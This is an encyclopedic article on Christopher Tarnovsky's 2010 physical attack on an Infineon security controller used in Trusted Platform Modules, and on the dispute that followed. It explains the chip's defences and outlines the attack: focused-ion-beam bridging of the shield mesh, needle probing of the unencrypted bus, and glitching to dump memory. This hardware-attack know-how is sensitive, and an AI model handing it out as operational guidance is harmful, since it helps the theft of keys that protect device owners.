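# The 2010 invasive break of an Infineon Trusted Platform Module chip

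## The chip and its defences

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip on a computer's motherboard that stores cryptographic keys, records which software the computer started, and signs statements about that record. Operating systems use it to protect disk-encryption keys, and company networks can use it to check a machine's state before letting it connect. Engineers call such a component a root of trust because every other security check in the device depends on it working correctly.

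In February 2010, at the Black Hat security conference near Washington, the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he had opened a chip from the family on which the German manufacturer Infineon based its Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) and read its data through needles placed on its internal wiring. Infineon had marketed the TPM as far stronger than any software protection. When it announced its model for version 1.2 of the TPM standard, Infineon (2005) described keys stored in the chip as almost as safe as a person's thoughts.

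### What a TPM does

The Trusted Computing Group, a not-for-profit industry consortium, writes the TPM standard. It succeeded an alliance that Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded in 1999, and by 2005 it had more than 100 member companies. The market research firm IDC estimated that as many as 100 million personal computers and servers contained a TPM in 2010 (Robertson, *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, Associated Press, 2010). The figure counts installed chips, whether or not they were in use. Owners had to switch the TPM on and could easily forget it was there, though computers with the greatest need for security typically had theirs running.

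Infineon's TPM had the part number SLB 9635 TT 1.2. *SLB9635TT1.2 / m1566a13 Security Target* (Noller, 2009), written for Infineon and later used by evaluators to test the chip, sets out its functions. The simplest is key storage. When someone takes ownership of the TPM, the chip generates a Storage Root Key, which never leaves it. The TPM uses this key to encrypt other keys, which can encrypt further keys. The computer can store the encrypted keys on an ordinary disk and load them back into the TPM whenever a program needs them, so a chip with a few dozen kilobytes of permanent memory can protect an unlimited number of keys. But anyone who learns the Storage Root Key can decrypt all of them.

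Measured start-up uses a set of protected registers, the Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). As the computer starts, each piece of software computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next piece before running it, and sends the hash to the TPM. Code outside the TPM takes the first measurement. The chip combines each new hash with the old value of the register:

PCR(new) = SHA-1( PCR(old) ‖ measurement )

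Here SHA-1 is a hash function with a 160-bit output, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can extend a register by this rule but cannot set it to a chosen value, and only a restart or a specially trusted process can clear it. If someone alters the boot loader, its hash changes, so the register's final value changes too, and no later measurement can practically restore the expected value.

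Sealing ties a secret to that record. The TPM encrypts the secret, such as a disk key, together with the PCR values required for its release and a value unique to the chip. It releases the secret only if it holds the right decryption key, the registers contain the required values and the unique value matches. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption can use a TPM for this purpose. A thief who moves the disk to another computer, or starts the original one from a modified system, does not get the key. However strong the chip is, sealing does not protect a disk key after its release, because the key then sits in the computer's main memory. Researchers have read such keys by chilling the memory chips and restarting the machine, as Ross Anderson recounts in his textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*.

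Attestation lets a remote computer check the same record. The TPM generates an Attestation Identity Key and signs the PCR values with it. The Endorsement Key, a key pair unique to each chip, provides evidence that the Attestation Identity Key is held in a genuine TPM. Infineon generated the pair in a secure room at its production site, certified the public half, and loaded the pair into the chip in encrypted form during manufacture. Anyone who extracted the signing keys could sign whatever PCR values they liked on an ordinary computer, so Noller's statement that a user can never make the TPM report false measurements is true only while those keys stay inside the chip.

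### Which chip Tarnovsky opened

Infineon based its TPM on the SLE66CX680PE, a smart-card controller, and added an interface for PC motherboards and a circuit that computes SHA-1 hashes. Noller reports that most of the other components stayed the same. According to *Infineon SLE66PE*, a page from the programming-tool vendor Keil, the controller belongs to the SLE 66PE family of smart-card chips, which have up to 68 kilobytes of rewritable permanent memory.

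Robertson reported that chips of this design were also used in satellite-TV equipment, smartphones and Microsoft's Xbox 360. A pay-TV card computes the keys that decrypt the channels a subscriber has paid for. In the Xbox, the chip helps block controllers and other accessories whose makers have not paid Microsoft a licence fee. Microsoft confirmed only that the console used Infineon chips. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) also lists identity cards. Tarnovsky mentioned the latest electronic passports, according to Security Magazine's *Identity Card Chip Vulnerable Claims Black Hat Speaker* (2010).

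The exact part is harder to identify because reports of the talk give different names. Wilson gives "SLE 66 CL PE", and Redmondmag's *Black Hat* gives the "SLE 66PE family of contactless interface microcontrollers". The most specific name, SLE 66CLX360PE, appears in *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm* (2010), a blog's repost of an article from the news site The H. Tarnovsky's published slides, *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010), mention Infineon only as a maker of chips with a certain type of processor. The abstract of the talk, Black Hat's *Hacking the Smartcard Chip* (2010), announces the compromise of a "current generation smartcard" without mentioning TPMs.

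In the product sheet *SLE66CLX800PE(M)* (2010), Infineon describes a sister chip with "CL" in its name as a controller for both contact and contactless operation, which is useful in a passport or travel card but not on a PC motherboard. The chip from which Infineon derived its TPM has no "CL" in its name, and sec-certs, a database of security certificates, lists it and the SLE66CLX360PE under separate certificates. Peter Laackmann of Infineon also said that the processor Tarnovsky cracked was meant only for smart cards. But Redmondmag reported that Tarnovsky said he had accessed almost all of the code from a TPM chip and had also copied data from Xbox 360 licensing chips.

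Tarnovsky certainly opened at least one member of the SLE 66PE family, whose architecture Infineon's TPM shared. It is unclear whether any of the chips he opened was an SLB 9635, and the part numbers suggest a contactless smart-card controller. The difference probably matters little for the hardware defences, since the TPM inherited most of them. It could matter more for the firmware, which Infineon wrote separately for the TPM.

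### Inside a security controller

A security controller is a small, complete computer on one piece of silicon, designed to keep stored data secret from someone who physically has the chip. The table shows the main parts of Infineon's TPM as listed by Noller. The German information security office repeated the list in its report on the chip, BSI (2009).

| Part | In the SLB 9635 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
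| Processor core | Compatible with the 8051, a common 8-bit design | Executes the instructions |
| ROM | 196 kB for firmware, 8 kB for factory tests | Holds program code fixed at manufacture |
| EEPROM | 68 kB | Holds keys, settings and updatable code, and keeps them without power |
| RAM | 256 bytes plus 12 kB | Holds working data while the chip runs |
| Coprocessors | Separate units for RSA, DES and SHA-1 | Perform the heavy cryptographic arithmetic |

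An address and data bus connects these parts. The data bus is the set of parallel wires that carries instructions and data between the memories and the core, and it is the usual target of attacks with needles. A recording of its traffic is effectively a transcript of the program as it runs. If the designers have not disguised the computation, the signal from a single bus wire can be enough to reconstruct an RSA or AES key, according to *Tamper Resistance*. Some early smart cards followed recommended practice and computed a checksum over their whole memory right after every reset, which sent all their code and data over the bus, where an attacker could record it.

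### The layers of defence

The outermost barrier on the silicon is the mesh, or active shield, a top layer of fine wires that covers the circuits. The chip can detect when someone cuts a wire or makes two of them touch. STMicroelectronics introduced the idea in 1995 with a single sensor line that zigzagged across the chip, but attackers could sometimes defeat such a line by holding it at its normal voltage with a needle. That trick doesn't work against changing signals, and Infineon sends a continuous stream of random data over the surface of its TPM. The mesh on an earlier generation of SLE 66 chips had four conductors (Tarnovsky, *Security Failures In Secure Devices*, 2008).

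Chips from different makers respond differently when the mesh breaks. Some STMicroelectronics chips erase the EEPROM, including the secrets stored there. *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011), by the security company IOActive, lists the lack of a penalty for opening the shield among the weaknesses of the SLE 66PE. Redmondmag, by contrast, reported that breaking the mesh's circuits would disable the chip. Both accounts can be right if the chip stops working without destroying its data.

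A memory encryption and decryption unit, which Infineon calls the MED, sits between the memories and the core, so a person who reads out the EEPROM or taps the wires next to it gets only encrypted data. IOActive considered the MED quite powerful if programmers used it properly, but noted a gap in the protection because the chip begins each run from an unencrypted section of ROM that the user cannot see.

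In this generation of chips, the encryption ends at the core. The core's instruction decoder is a fixed circuit that turns each bit pattern into a particular action. In the 8051 instruction set, for example, the byte 04 (in hexadecimal) adds one to the main register and the byte 22 returns from a subroutine. An encrypted byte would trigger the wrong action or none, so the MED must decrypt every instruction before it reaches the decoder. On a photograph of an earlier SLE 66 chip, Tarnovsky drew a red line across the bus to mark where the clear text began. He found the eight data wires beyond that line in numerical order, from 0 to 7, so an eavesdropper would not have to work out which wire was which.

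Engineers can close this gap only with a core that computes on encrypted values. Infineon built such a core in a later generation of chips, for which it advertises encryption of the processor, memory, bus and cache, and two processor units that calculate on encrypted data.

The TPM has sensors that monitor voltage, clock frequency, temperature and electromagnetic radiation, and it resets itself when a reading leaves the permitted range. This is meant to counter attackers who lower the supply voltage or speed up the clock until signals arrive late and the processor makes a mistake they can exploit, such as skipping a password check. Light is a particular concern because it makes transistors conduct, so a flash can flip a bit, and because attackers need light to work under an optical microscope. Tarnovsky mentioned optical sensors among the chip's defences. Such sensors work only while the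 chip has power, as Noller concedes in a footnote, so they cannot stop anyone from dissecting an unpowered sample to learn its layout.

Software traps form the last layer. At start-up the TPM compares a hash of its firmware with the expected value and tests its tamper markers, and it shuts down if either check fails. The memory management unit interrupts any program that tries to access memory outside its permissions. Many smart-card chips also have a watchdog timer, which resets the processor unless the running program keeps resetting the timer, so an attacker who diverts the processor from its normal program soon loses control of it. Tarnovsky told Robertson that avoiding the traps in the Infineon chip's software was a "huge problem", and he compared the chip to a ticking time bomb.

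### Ways to attack a chip physically

Specialists sort physical attacks by how far the attacker goes into the device. A non-invasive attack leaves the chip as it is. In power analysis, the best-known example, the attacker measures the current the chip draws while it encrypts and works out the key from small variations. A semi-invasive attack removes the plastic package to expose the silicon, a step known as decapsulation, but leaves intact the thin glass layer that seals the circuits. The attacker can then shine a laser on chosen transistors to cause errors or read their state. An invasive attack, such as Tarnovsky's, goes through the glass and touches or alters the wiring.

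Invasive work on a modern chip requires two tools. One is the focused ion beam (FIB) workstation, which resembles a scanning electron microscope but fires ions instead of electrons. A weak beam images the surface, and a stronger one cuts into it with a useful resolution below 10 nanometres. If the operator adds a suitable gas, the beam breaks it down and leaves a tiny deposit of metal or insulator, so the machine can both cut wires and lay new ones. Chip companies use it to inspect and repair prototypes, and many physics and materials laboratories own one.

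*Tamper Resistance* describes the standard method for getting past a mesh with a focused ion beam while the chip has no power and the shield cannot respond. The operator drills a hole through the mesh to the target wire, fills it with insulator, then drills a narrower hole through the middle of the insulator and fills that with metal. The operator then adds a platinum cross a few micrometres wide on top as a landing pad, connected to the buried wire and isolated from the mesh.

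The probing needle uses that pad. A probing station is a microscope with precise mechanical arms that lower very fine needles onto the surface of a running chip. Each needle connects one wire to outside instruments. The attacker can read the wire's signal, or force the wire to a chosen value at a chosen moment to feed the processor an instruction that its program does not contain. The needle also adds an electrical load to a wire that carries only a weak signal, which can upset the chip. Older smart cards needed little preparation for probing. Tarnovsky (2009), in *What The Hell Is Inside There?*, judged that an attacker needed to make FIB edits first on most newer cards, including the SLE 66PE.

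Tarnovsky, a former computer-security specialist in the US Army, had worked for ten years on anti-piracy, chip design and reverse engineering at NDS, a pay-TV security company. By 2010 he ran his own consultancy, Flylogic Engineering, in Vista, California. At Black Hat in 2008, he had shown photographs of two previous generations of the SLE 66, with the unencrypted part of the bus marked on each.

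## How Tarnovsky opened the chip and read its data

Tarnovsky gave his talk on 2 February 2010 in Arlington, Virginia. In its programme, Black Hat (2010) said the talk would cover the whole attack in order, with 60 percent on hardware and 40 percent on software. Tarnovsky's published slides are much less detailed. They are essentially a checklist for attacking any modern security controller, and they do not name the chip he had broken. The details about the Infineon chip come from reporters who covered the talk and from posts that his team wrote for a blog on IOActive's website. A video of the talk is also online.

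The sequence is fairly clear from these sources. Tarnovsky dissected sample chips to learn the layout of the circuits and used images of the layers to plan a route. He then cut a small path through the shield of an intact chip and put needles on the bus at a point where instructions travel unencrypted. Finally, he disturbed the processor to make it read out its own memory.

### Sample chips and a map of the layers

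Tarnovsky began by buying chips in bulk for pennies apiece, according to *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip*, a report in GCN, a trade magazine for government IT staff. He needed many because most ways of studying a chip destroy it. Stripping off a metal layer to see the one below permanently disables the chip, and a slip with the ion beam or a needle can ruin it too. Wilson reported that Tarnovsky went through many chips and needles. Losing a chip did little harm, because all chips of one type have the same circuits and differ only in the data they hold. A wire found on a dissected sample is in the same place on the chip whose secrets the attacker wants.

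Tarnovsky next decapsulated the chips. Robertson wrote that Tarnovsky soaked them in acid, which dissolved their hard shells. He then examined the bare silicon under a microscope. In his slides, Tarnovsky lists what to look for at this stage: whether a mesh covers the chip, how the data bus runs from the memories, and where to find the bond pads (the metal contacts that connect the silicon to its package). Markings on the silicon can also lead to public documentation of the part.

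To see the wiring, Tarnovsky took the samples apart one layer at a time and photographed each layer with optical and electron microscopes. The chip has three layers of metal wiring in the areas that matter to an attacker, with the mesh as a fourth layer on top. Signals can pass between layers through vertical connections, so a single picture rarely shows where a signal goes. He stacked and aligned the pictures in Adobe Photoshop so he could follow a signal from layer to layer and look for places on the surface where a hole would reach it.

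*Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits* (Wang, Forte and colleagues, 2017) divides this work into two problems. The attacker first reconstructs the netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them, and uses it to identify the wires worth tapping. Commercial software can extract much of the netlist automatically from images of the layers. The attacker then has to find those wires on an intact chip, where the upper layers hide them, so he decides where to drill by measuring from reference marks visible on the surface. Tarnovsky used Photoshop as a cheap way to prepare for this step.

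### Getting through the mesh

The mesh prevents an attacker from digging straight down to the bus. IOActive's *Infineon / ST Mesh Comparison* (2010), which Tarnovsky's team published twelve days after the talk, compares Infineon's mesh with that of its competitor STMicroelectronics (ST). The two chips are otherwise built alike, with four metal layers and a manufacturing process of about 140 nanometres, roughly the size of their smallest features.

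| | Infineon | ST |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing circuits | 20 (five zones with four circuits each) | One wire, which zigzags across the whole chip |
| Other wires in the shield | None mentioned | Ground wires, which an attacker can usually cut away without penalty |
| Result of powering up with a badly repaired mesh | No permanent penalty | Erasure of the permanent memory if the sensing wire's voltage is low |

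Within a zone of the Infineon mesh, each of the four circuits appears as many parallel wires, which join at the top or bottom of the chip through the metal layer underneath. Infineon randomly varies the spacing of the four circuits between chip designs, so an attacker cannot tell from position alone which wires belong to the same circuit.

Tarnovsky got past the mesh by adding metal bridges, each connecting two points on the same circuit on either side of a planned hole. The random data that the chip sends through the circuit crosses the bridge and arrives unchanged, so the attacker can cut away the original wire between the two points. A bridge between two different circuits would mix their signals, which the chip can detect, so Tarnovsky first had to work out which wire belonged to which circuit. Wilson called the result a "bridge map". According to GCN, the map allowed Tarnovsky to punch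 holes 3 microns across into the layers below. Infineon sets the arrangement of the wires for a whole chip design, so one map should work for every chip of that design.

Wang and colleagues describe a simpler method, the bypass attack, in which the attacker drills a hole narrow enough not to cut through any wire of the mesh. It works best on a shield with wide wires and wide gaps. In 2011 IOActive pointed to such a shield on the ST23, a newly certified ST chip, with wires almost 1 micron wide and gaps of 1 to 2 microns. Infineon's mesh was so dense that it looked like a dark, solid surface except at high magnification. A hole 3 microns across, about twenty times as wide as the chip's smallest features, could hardly have missed every wire, which probably explains why Tarnovsky needed bridges.

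Press accounts of how Tarnovsky got past the chip's mesh wiring seem to contradict each other, but they fit together if they describe different chips. Robertson wrote that he used rust remover to help take off layers of the mesh, Wilson that he reached the bus without disturbing it, and GCN that he bridged it and made holes in it. GCN distinguishes the samples that Tarnovsky stripped for photographs from the intact chip that he attacked afterwards. The rust remover makes sense for the samples, while on the attacked chip the mesh stayed in place, with bridges and holes in it. Wilson's description is then correct for the signals in the mesh, which still arrived as the chip expected, though Tarnovsky had altered the metal. Tarnovsky's slides support this reading, since he writes there that getting past a mesh most likely requires edits with a focused ion beam.

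GCN and Redmondmag reported that breaking the mesh's circuits would disable the chip. The chip apparently keeps its data, though, since IOActive states in the mesh comparison that Infineon does not permanently penalise an attacker who powers it up with a badly repaired mesh. An attacker who makes a mistake can correct the repair with the ion beam and try again.

That second chance matters more on the target than on the samples, because an attacker can replace a blank chip for pennies but can't replace a particular person's TPM. On the ST chip, a failed repair destroys the secrets as soon as the sensing wire reads low with the power on, whether or not the processor is running. Tarnovsky showed in his 2008 slides that ST had moved towards this response over several generations. The first ST mesh was a perforated metal plate that an attacker could open without the chip detecting it. A break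 in the second stopped the processor, and a break in the third or fourth erased the EEPROM.

ST's single wire, by contrast, was easier to bypass. Some of its newer chips sent a signal through the wire that looked analogue, but the team found after a few minutes of testing that the old trick of holding the wire at a fixed voltage still worked. In an earlier post, IOActive (2007) reported that Flylogic had broken an ST mesh without a focused ion beam. Infineon's 20-circuit shield took more work to cross, but mistakes on ST's had worse consequences because it erased the memory. A single mesh could have combined both protections.

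### Putting needles on the bus

Tarnovsky targeted the processor core because the rest of the chip handles only encrypted data. IOActive described the layout of this family and its predecessors as very modular, with the memories, the encryption unit and the core in separate blocks. Recognising these blocks helped him find the unencrypted section of the bus, which runs between the encryption unit and the core. The design also went back to a 600-nanometre version from around 1998, so his earlier work on the family was still useful.

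Infineon's product information for an older SLE 66 chip advertised a "security optimized layout and layout scrambling", but Tarnovsky followed the wires from the ROM and found no scrambling on its data outputs or address inputs. In his 2008 slides, he quoted the phrase beside a photograph of the main bus and asked where the scrambling was. The designers of a Motorola smart-card chip from the late 1990s did use scrambling, changing the order of the eight data wires just before the instruction decoder. A person listening on the bus would record instructions with their bits in the wrong order, and would need to understand that part of the core to put them right.

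Once he had reached the wires, Tarnovsky faced problems of a more ordinary kind. IOActive later listed them and attributed most of the project's duration to them:

- The electrical load of the needles slowed the signals on the wires. Tarnovsky reported in 2009 that current smart-card chips ran at up to 33 MHz, which leaves about 30 billionths of a second for each clock cycle. If a signal arrives too late, the processor reads the wrong value and the program fails. His 2008 slides recommend an amplifier with very low capacitance between the needle and the instruments.
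- The core ran at only 1.8 volts. The signals had to go through a converter that raised them to the voltage of the recording equipment, again without loading the chip.
- The team had to power the chip inside the vacuum chamber of the ion-beam machine. IOActive does not explain why. One plausible reason is that the operator could then test a repaired mesh before taking the chip out.
- Each cut through the metal layers could create a short circuit. Stray metal along the side of a hole can connect two layers that the designers had separated.
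- The small size of the chip itself caused further, minor difficulties.

These problems arise on any chip with features smaller than about 200 nanometres, not from Infineon's security design. The manufacturing process therefore delayed Tarnovsky at least as much as the protection did. IOActive wrote that his techniques also apply to competing security controllers such as the SecureAVR, SmartMX, ST21 and ST23.

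Timing was another difficulty because modern security controllers run on an internal clock that is not synchronized with the external clock. An attacker who wants to compare recordings or interfere at a chosen moment needs a fixed reference point, and according to Tarnovsky's slides, the reset signal is the only one available. The SLE 66PE made timing easier because it always starts on the external clock after power-up. During that phase, the attacker supplies the clock and can know fairly precisely which step the processor has reached.

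The bus that Tarnovsky wiretapped lies entirely inside the chip and connects its own memories to its own core. Robertson incorrectly described the wiretap as eavesdropping on instructions between the chip and the computer's memory. The focused ion beam workstation fires ions, and the needles belong to the probing station. GCN mistakenly described the workstation as a type of electron microscope that can manipulate tiny needles. MIT Technology Review's *Hope in Hardware* (2010) includes a photograph of the workstation.

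### From listening to copying the memory

An attacker listening to the bus through needles captures only the data that the program uses while he records, so he misses any key it does not use in that time. To copy the whole memory, he has to make the processor read all of it.

He also has to wait until the chip has left the unencrypted section of ROM where it starts and has loaded the key for the encrypted ROM. IOActive noted that an attacker who interferes too early sees only the contents of Infineon's unencrypted ROM.

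After that point, the attacker can use a glitch, a brief disturbance of the chip's supply voltage, clock or light exposure that causes the processor to make a mistake. Tarnovsky's 2008 slides give the example of a timed flash of light that changes the data pointer, a register that holds the memory address an 8051 processor will read next. The processor then reads from an address the programmer did not intend.

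Driving a bus wire with a needle can have a similar effect. In two recordings from 2008, Tarnovsky first listened to a data wire and then forced it to zero.

In the 2010 slides, Tarnovsky describes the final step as briefly glitching the device so that the processor leaks code and data, which the attacker records from the bus or the chip's ordinary communication line. Programs on these chips often send data out, for example to answer a card reader's request. If a glitch corrupts the address or byte count, the program can keep sending whatever comes next in memory. Tarnovsky observed that most developers trust the chip to execute their code as written. A program that checks important conditions only once has no protection if the processor skips the check.

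The memory encryption does not stop this kind of copying. The encryption unit decrypts each byte on its way to the core, whether the programmer or the attacker caused the read, so the attacker never needs to learn the key or the cipher.

The software traps Tarnovsky complained about to Robertson must have complicated this stage most. Nearly half of the talk concerned software, but no published account explains how he avoided the traps on the Infineon chip, and this is the largest gap in the written record of the attack.

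### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

Tarnovsky told GCN that he liked Infineon's chips a lot, and he compared the inside of the one he had broken to Fort Knox because its designers had built the security in layers. In 2011 IOActive still called the SLE 66PE very secure, but disputed the claim that Tarnovsky had declared the chip the best device on the market. It wrote that every competing product has its own strengths and weaknesses.

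IOActive listed the mesh as a strength, since it covered the whole chip evenly and in separate sections. It also listed the bond pads, which run up the middle of the chip in this family. It did not explain why that helps, but contacts there may get in the way of needles and ion-beam edits. Two other strengths concern memory addresses. The chip automatically advances the base address from which it reads, and it mixes physical addresses (actual positions in memory) with virtual ones (the positions the program uses). Both features probably make it harder for an attacker to tell which part of memory a recorded byte came from, and so to put a copy in the correct order.

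The weaknesses IOActive listed mostly made the chip easier to understand. Besides the modular layout and the old design, they included a core that works from microcode in a regular grid of logic, which is probably easier to recognise and decode under a microscope than logic scattered across the chip. IOActive also listed the small number of metal layers. With only three below the shield, Tarnovsky had less material to cut through and fewer wires between the surface and his target.

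Infineon could have corrected some of these weaknesses without redesigning the core. Erasing after a mesh break was already standard on ST chips, and starting on an external clock is also a narrow problem. The modular layout is harder to change, because engineers use separate blocks to design and test a chip efficiently. IOActive advised buyers to ask whether a chip's processor ever runs on an external clock, how the chip responds when its shield is opened, how small its manufacturing process is, how many metal layers it has, and which laboratories evaluated it.

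### What the public record proves

The evidence that Tarnovsky read data from an Infineon security controller is good, although nearly all of it comes from him. He told Wilson that he had sent Infineon video and the code he had just shown the Black Hat audience. Joe Grand, a hardware hacker who also spoke at the conference, saw the presentation and told Robertson that chip companies should take it seriously. Infineon, which had an interest in disputing the break, acknowledged that such an attack was possible. The mesh comparison also contains details that probably only someone with close access to the chip would have.

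Only three of the press reports appear to be independent of one another, those by Robertson, Wilson and GCN, and all three rely on what Tarnovsky said or showed. CBS News carried Robertson's Associated Press story. LinuxSecurity's *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM chip* and the blog post *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm* both reproduce parts of one article from The H, and LinuxSecurity notes that the original is no longer available.

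| Claim | Reported by | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| He reached the unencrypted bus of an SLE 66PE chip | GCN, Wilson | Talk, with code shown to the audience, and later technical posts |
| He read almost all the code of a TPM | GCN | His statement |
| He copied data from Xbox 360 licensing chips | GCN; also *hacker extracts crypto key from tpm*, for a licence key | His statement |
| He read RSA and DES keys from a TPM | LinuxSecurity | Press report without a published key or recording |
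| He could read every key and secret on the chips | GCN | His statement, and an inference from the method |

Every TPM with the same firmware version contains the same code, so someone who reads it learns how the chip works and may find mistakes in the code. The Storage Root Key and the Endorsement Key are different on each chip and protect an individual owner. An attacker who has read almost all the code has not necessarily read either key. None of the press accounts describes Tarnovsky using an extracted key to decrypt a disk or sign a false statement about a computer.

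The method makes it plausible that Tarnovsky could get any piece of information stored on the chips, as he claimed. A key has to travel from the permanent memory to the unit that uses it, and if it crosses the unencrypted section of the bus, he can record it with the needles. But he has not published the path that keys take inside the SLB 9635, which has separate units for RSA and DES. He also told GCN that he still had unanswered questions about the chips' operation and security, which casts some doubt on his claim.

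Tarnovsky does not appear to have published a paper on the attack, and no other laboratory appears to have published a repeat of it. Later literature can make the details seem documented. Wang and colleagues write that Tarnovsky probed the firmware of the SLE 66CX680P/PE by rewiring its mesh with a focused ion beam. That part number is close to that of the controller from which Infineon derived its TPM. However, they cite only his 2008 talk, given two years before he presented the break. Its slides show an Infineon mesh and the location of the clear bus on earlier chips, but do not describe anyone rewiring the mesh.

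Related work has shown that the general approach is sound. Tarnovsky (2012) announced an analysis of a TPM from ST in *Attacking TPM Part 2*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference. In 2010 he had told Robertson that he could not be sure whether the attack would work on other manufacturers' TPMs, so this talk extended his claim. But it was the same researcher's work on a different chip, so it does not confirm the Infineon result.

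Researchers from Berlin's Technical University and IOActive later reached a chip's circuits from the back, where a mesh on the front offers no protection. According to iTnews' *Ion beam used to wiretap secure chips*, they ground the silicon down to 30 micrometres, located the area where the encryption was running with an infrared camera, and then used a focused ion beam. They demonstrated the technique on a low-security Atmel chip and concluded that it would also work on highly secure ones. In 2017, Wang and colleagues still knew of no adequate defence against attacks from the back.

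By 2015, other researchers had found that placing needles on a few wires was not enough to analyse some smart cards. Black Hat's *Advanced IC Reverse Engineering Techniques* (2015) announced a study of a widely used pay-TV card whose makers had built parts of their secret algorithms directly into the circuits. Reading the program on the bus does not reveal those parts, so the researchers had to extract and analyse the chip's full netlist.

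## What Tarnovsky claimed and how Infineon answered

Infineon publicly accepted that a skilled attacker could open one of its chips and read it, but disagreed with Tarnovsky about what that meant for users. Tarnovsky argued that vendors had oversold their protection and that his method worked on far more than one chip model. Infineon and the Trusted Computing Group answered that they had always known about physical attacks and that very few people could carry one out.

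### The disclosure

Tarnovsky told Redmondmag that he had reported the attack to Infineon about a month before the talk, which puts the report in early January 2010. He told Wilson that Infineon first said that what he had done was impossible, and that he heard nothing more after sending the company video and code. He said he had also informed officials at the TPM standards organisation, who had not replied.

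Only Tarnovsky has described this exchange. No press report names the Infineon employee who answered him or prints the message. He also told Redmondmag that Infineon was "not happy at all" and knew he had broken the device, which is hard to reconcile with the company having gone silent. Either there was further contact or he was guessing.

Infineon did not immediately answer Redmondmag's request for comment, but on 8 February, six days after the talk, Robertson quoted Joerg Borchert, a vice president in the company's chip card and security division. Infineon said it had known when testing its chips that this type of attack was possible. Independent tests had found that the attack required so much skill that it was unlikely to affect many users. "The risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer," Borchert said. In the same story, the Trusted Computing Group called the attack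 "exceedingly difficult to replicate in a real-world environment".

Peter Laackmann, who worked on product security at Infineon, went further in an interview with the German news service heise Security, which *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* summarises. He denied that Infineon considered such attacks unfeasible, and said that TPMs were not uncrackable and that Infineon did not advertise them as such. The possibility of such an attack had already come up during an earlier evaluation, and Infineon's own researchers had apparently carried it out successfully quite some time before.

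Engadget's *Christopher Tarnovsky hacks Infineon's 'unhackable' chip, we prepare for false-advertising litigation* treated Borchert's statement as a retreat from "impossible". That may be unfair to Infineon, because whoever first answered Tarnovsky may not have known about the internal tests. But if Laackmann was right about those tests, the first reply contradicted what the company already knew.

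No outside laboratory has published a repeat of the attack, but Laackmann's statement suggests that Infineon's own researchers had managed something similar. It is a second-hand report, though, and does not specify which chip they opened or how.

### Tarnovsky's case against the vendors

Tarnovsky told Robertson, "You've trusted this chip to hold your secrets, but your secrets aren't that safe." He mainly objected to how vendors described their products. He praised Infineon's engineering and told Redmondmag that he was not attacking the company specifically, but said chips in general "are not as secure as the vendors tell you they are".

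Tarnovsky told Wilson that the project had taken so long mainly because he had to learn how to do it, and that it was "not incredibly hard" for someone who knew the steps. This is his best argument. If he is right, Infineon can't fairly claim credit for most of the delay, because the chip's protection lasts only until one capable person has learned the method. After that, every chip of the same design is much easier to open.

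According to Security Magazine, Tarnovsky also told ZDNet Asia that ordinary customers should "absolutely" be worried, because the chip was among the most popular and was used in a great many devices. This goes further than his evidence, which showed that an expert with a chip in his laboratory could read it. The risk to a particular customer also depends on whether anyone with those skills wants that customer's data enough to steal the device.

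Tarnovsky had a commercial interest in the dispute. His company, Flylogic, sold reports on how well chips resisted this kind of attack, which customers could use to demand improvements from the manufacturer or to choose a different part. He did not intend to publish the details of his method, which kept it from imitators but also prevented other researchers from checking how much of the work had to be done only once.

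### The case for the TPM

Infineon and the Trusted Computing Group held that no chip can resist an attacker with unlimited resources. The Trusted Computing Group told Robertson that it had "never claimed" a physical attack was impossible, given enough time, equipment, knowledge and money, and that no form of security could meet that standard. A manufacturer can only make the attack harder. By that measure the SLE 66 had done well, since Tarnovsky, one of the most experienced people in the field, had needed months and a specialised laboratory to break it.

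Someone using Tarnovsky's method has to steal each computer and work on its chip individually, whereas a flaw in Windows can expose millions of machines to one person over the internet. Borchert acknowledged that a single machine could hold very valuable information, but said that this was "not our task to manage". He said the chip provided a certain level of security and was better than having no encryption. The Trusted Computing Group also said that the TPM was the most cost-effective way to secure a PC.

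These arguments are reasonable for a company worried about lost laptops, but weaker for customers whose opponents are governments. IEEE Spectrum quoted the Trusted Computing Group's website, which listed "confidential government communications" among the uses that a TPM could make more secure. Robert Charette, who wrote the article, thought the attack was impractical for an average hacker, but guessed that government security agencies had already done the same or soon would.

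Some support for that guess appeared later. In *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, Schneier quotes a report by The Intercept, based on the Snowden documents, that researchers at a 2010 CIA conference had boasted of extracting BitLocker's encryption keys. This does not establish that anyone had used needles on an Infineon chip.

Borchert's comparison with an unencrypted computer also leaves out the option of encrypting files with software and a strong password that never enters the TPM. Robertson noted that Tarnovsky's attack would not unlock data protected this way, but that many owners did not take this precaution because they assumed the TPM already protected them.

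If customers must judge whether a chip is strong enough for their data, they need an accurate description of its strength. Laackmann's statement that Infineon did not advertise its TPMs as uncrackable seems literally true, but the company had encouraged high expectations. Its 2005 announcement compared keys in the chip to a person's thoughts. When the TPM received its security certificate, Infineon said that it had passed the "most stringent security tests currently defined for PC security", according to Electronic Specifier's *Infineon's TPM Security Chips Receive Global TCG and Common Criteria Certification*. Infineon did not promise in either statement that the chip was unreadable, but a buyer would hardly have learned from them that the company's own staff had apparently read it.

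Laackmann also said that the product family was obsolete and that the cracked processor was meant only for smart cards. Both claims are open to question. The family had a successor, but Robertson described the hacked chip as a flagship model, and the German information security office had published its report on Infineon's TPM only the year before. In slides from July 2009, Tarnovsky listed the SLE 66P and 66PE among the smart-card chips he found in current use. Laackmann's second claim is hard to reconcile with Borchert's remark about "attacking one computer", which only makes sense for a TPM.

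In 2013, Laackmann publicly criticised the reassurances that vendors offer after an attack. In *25 Jahre Chipkarten-Angriffe*, a talk at a hacker conference in Germany, Laackmann and Janke (2013), who led Infineon's internal group of attack experts, listed manufacturers' statements that the audience should distrust, including "Attacks are impossible" and "You would need an electron microscope to do that". They then showed photographs of an electron microscope that they had set up in a living room. They also noted that a focused ion beam could get around conventional shields and meshes on practically all modern chips. In 2010, Laackmann had pointed out that Tarnovsky's attack needed special equipment. This was true, but he later advised against relying on such a barrier for long.

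### How others reacted

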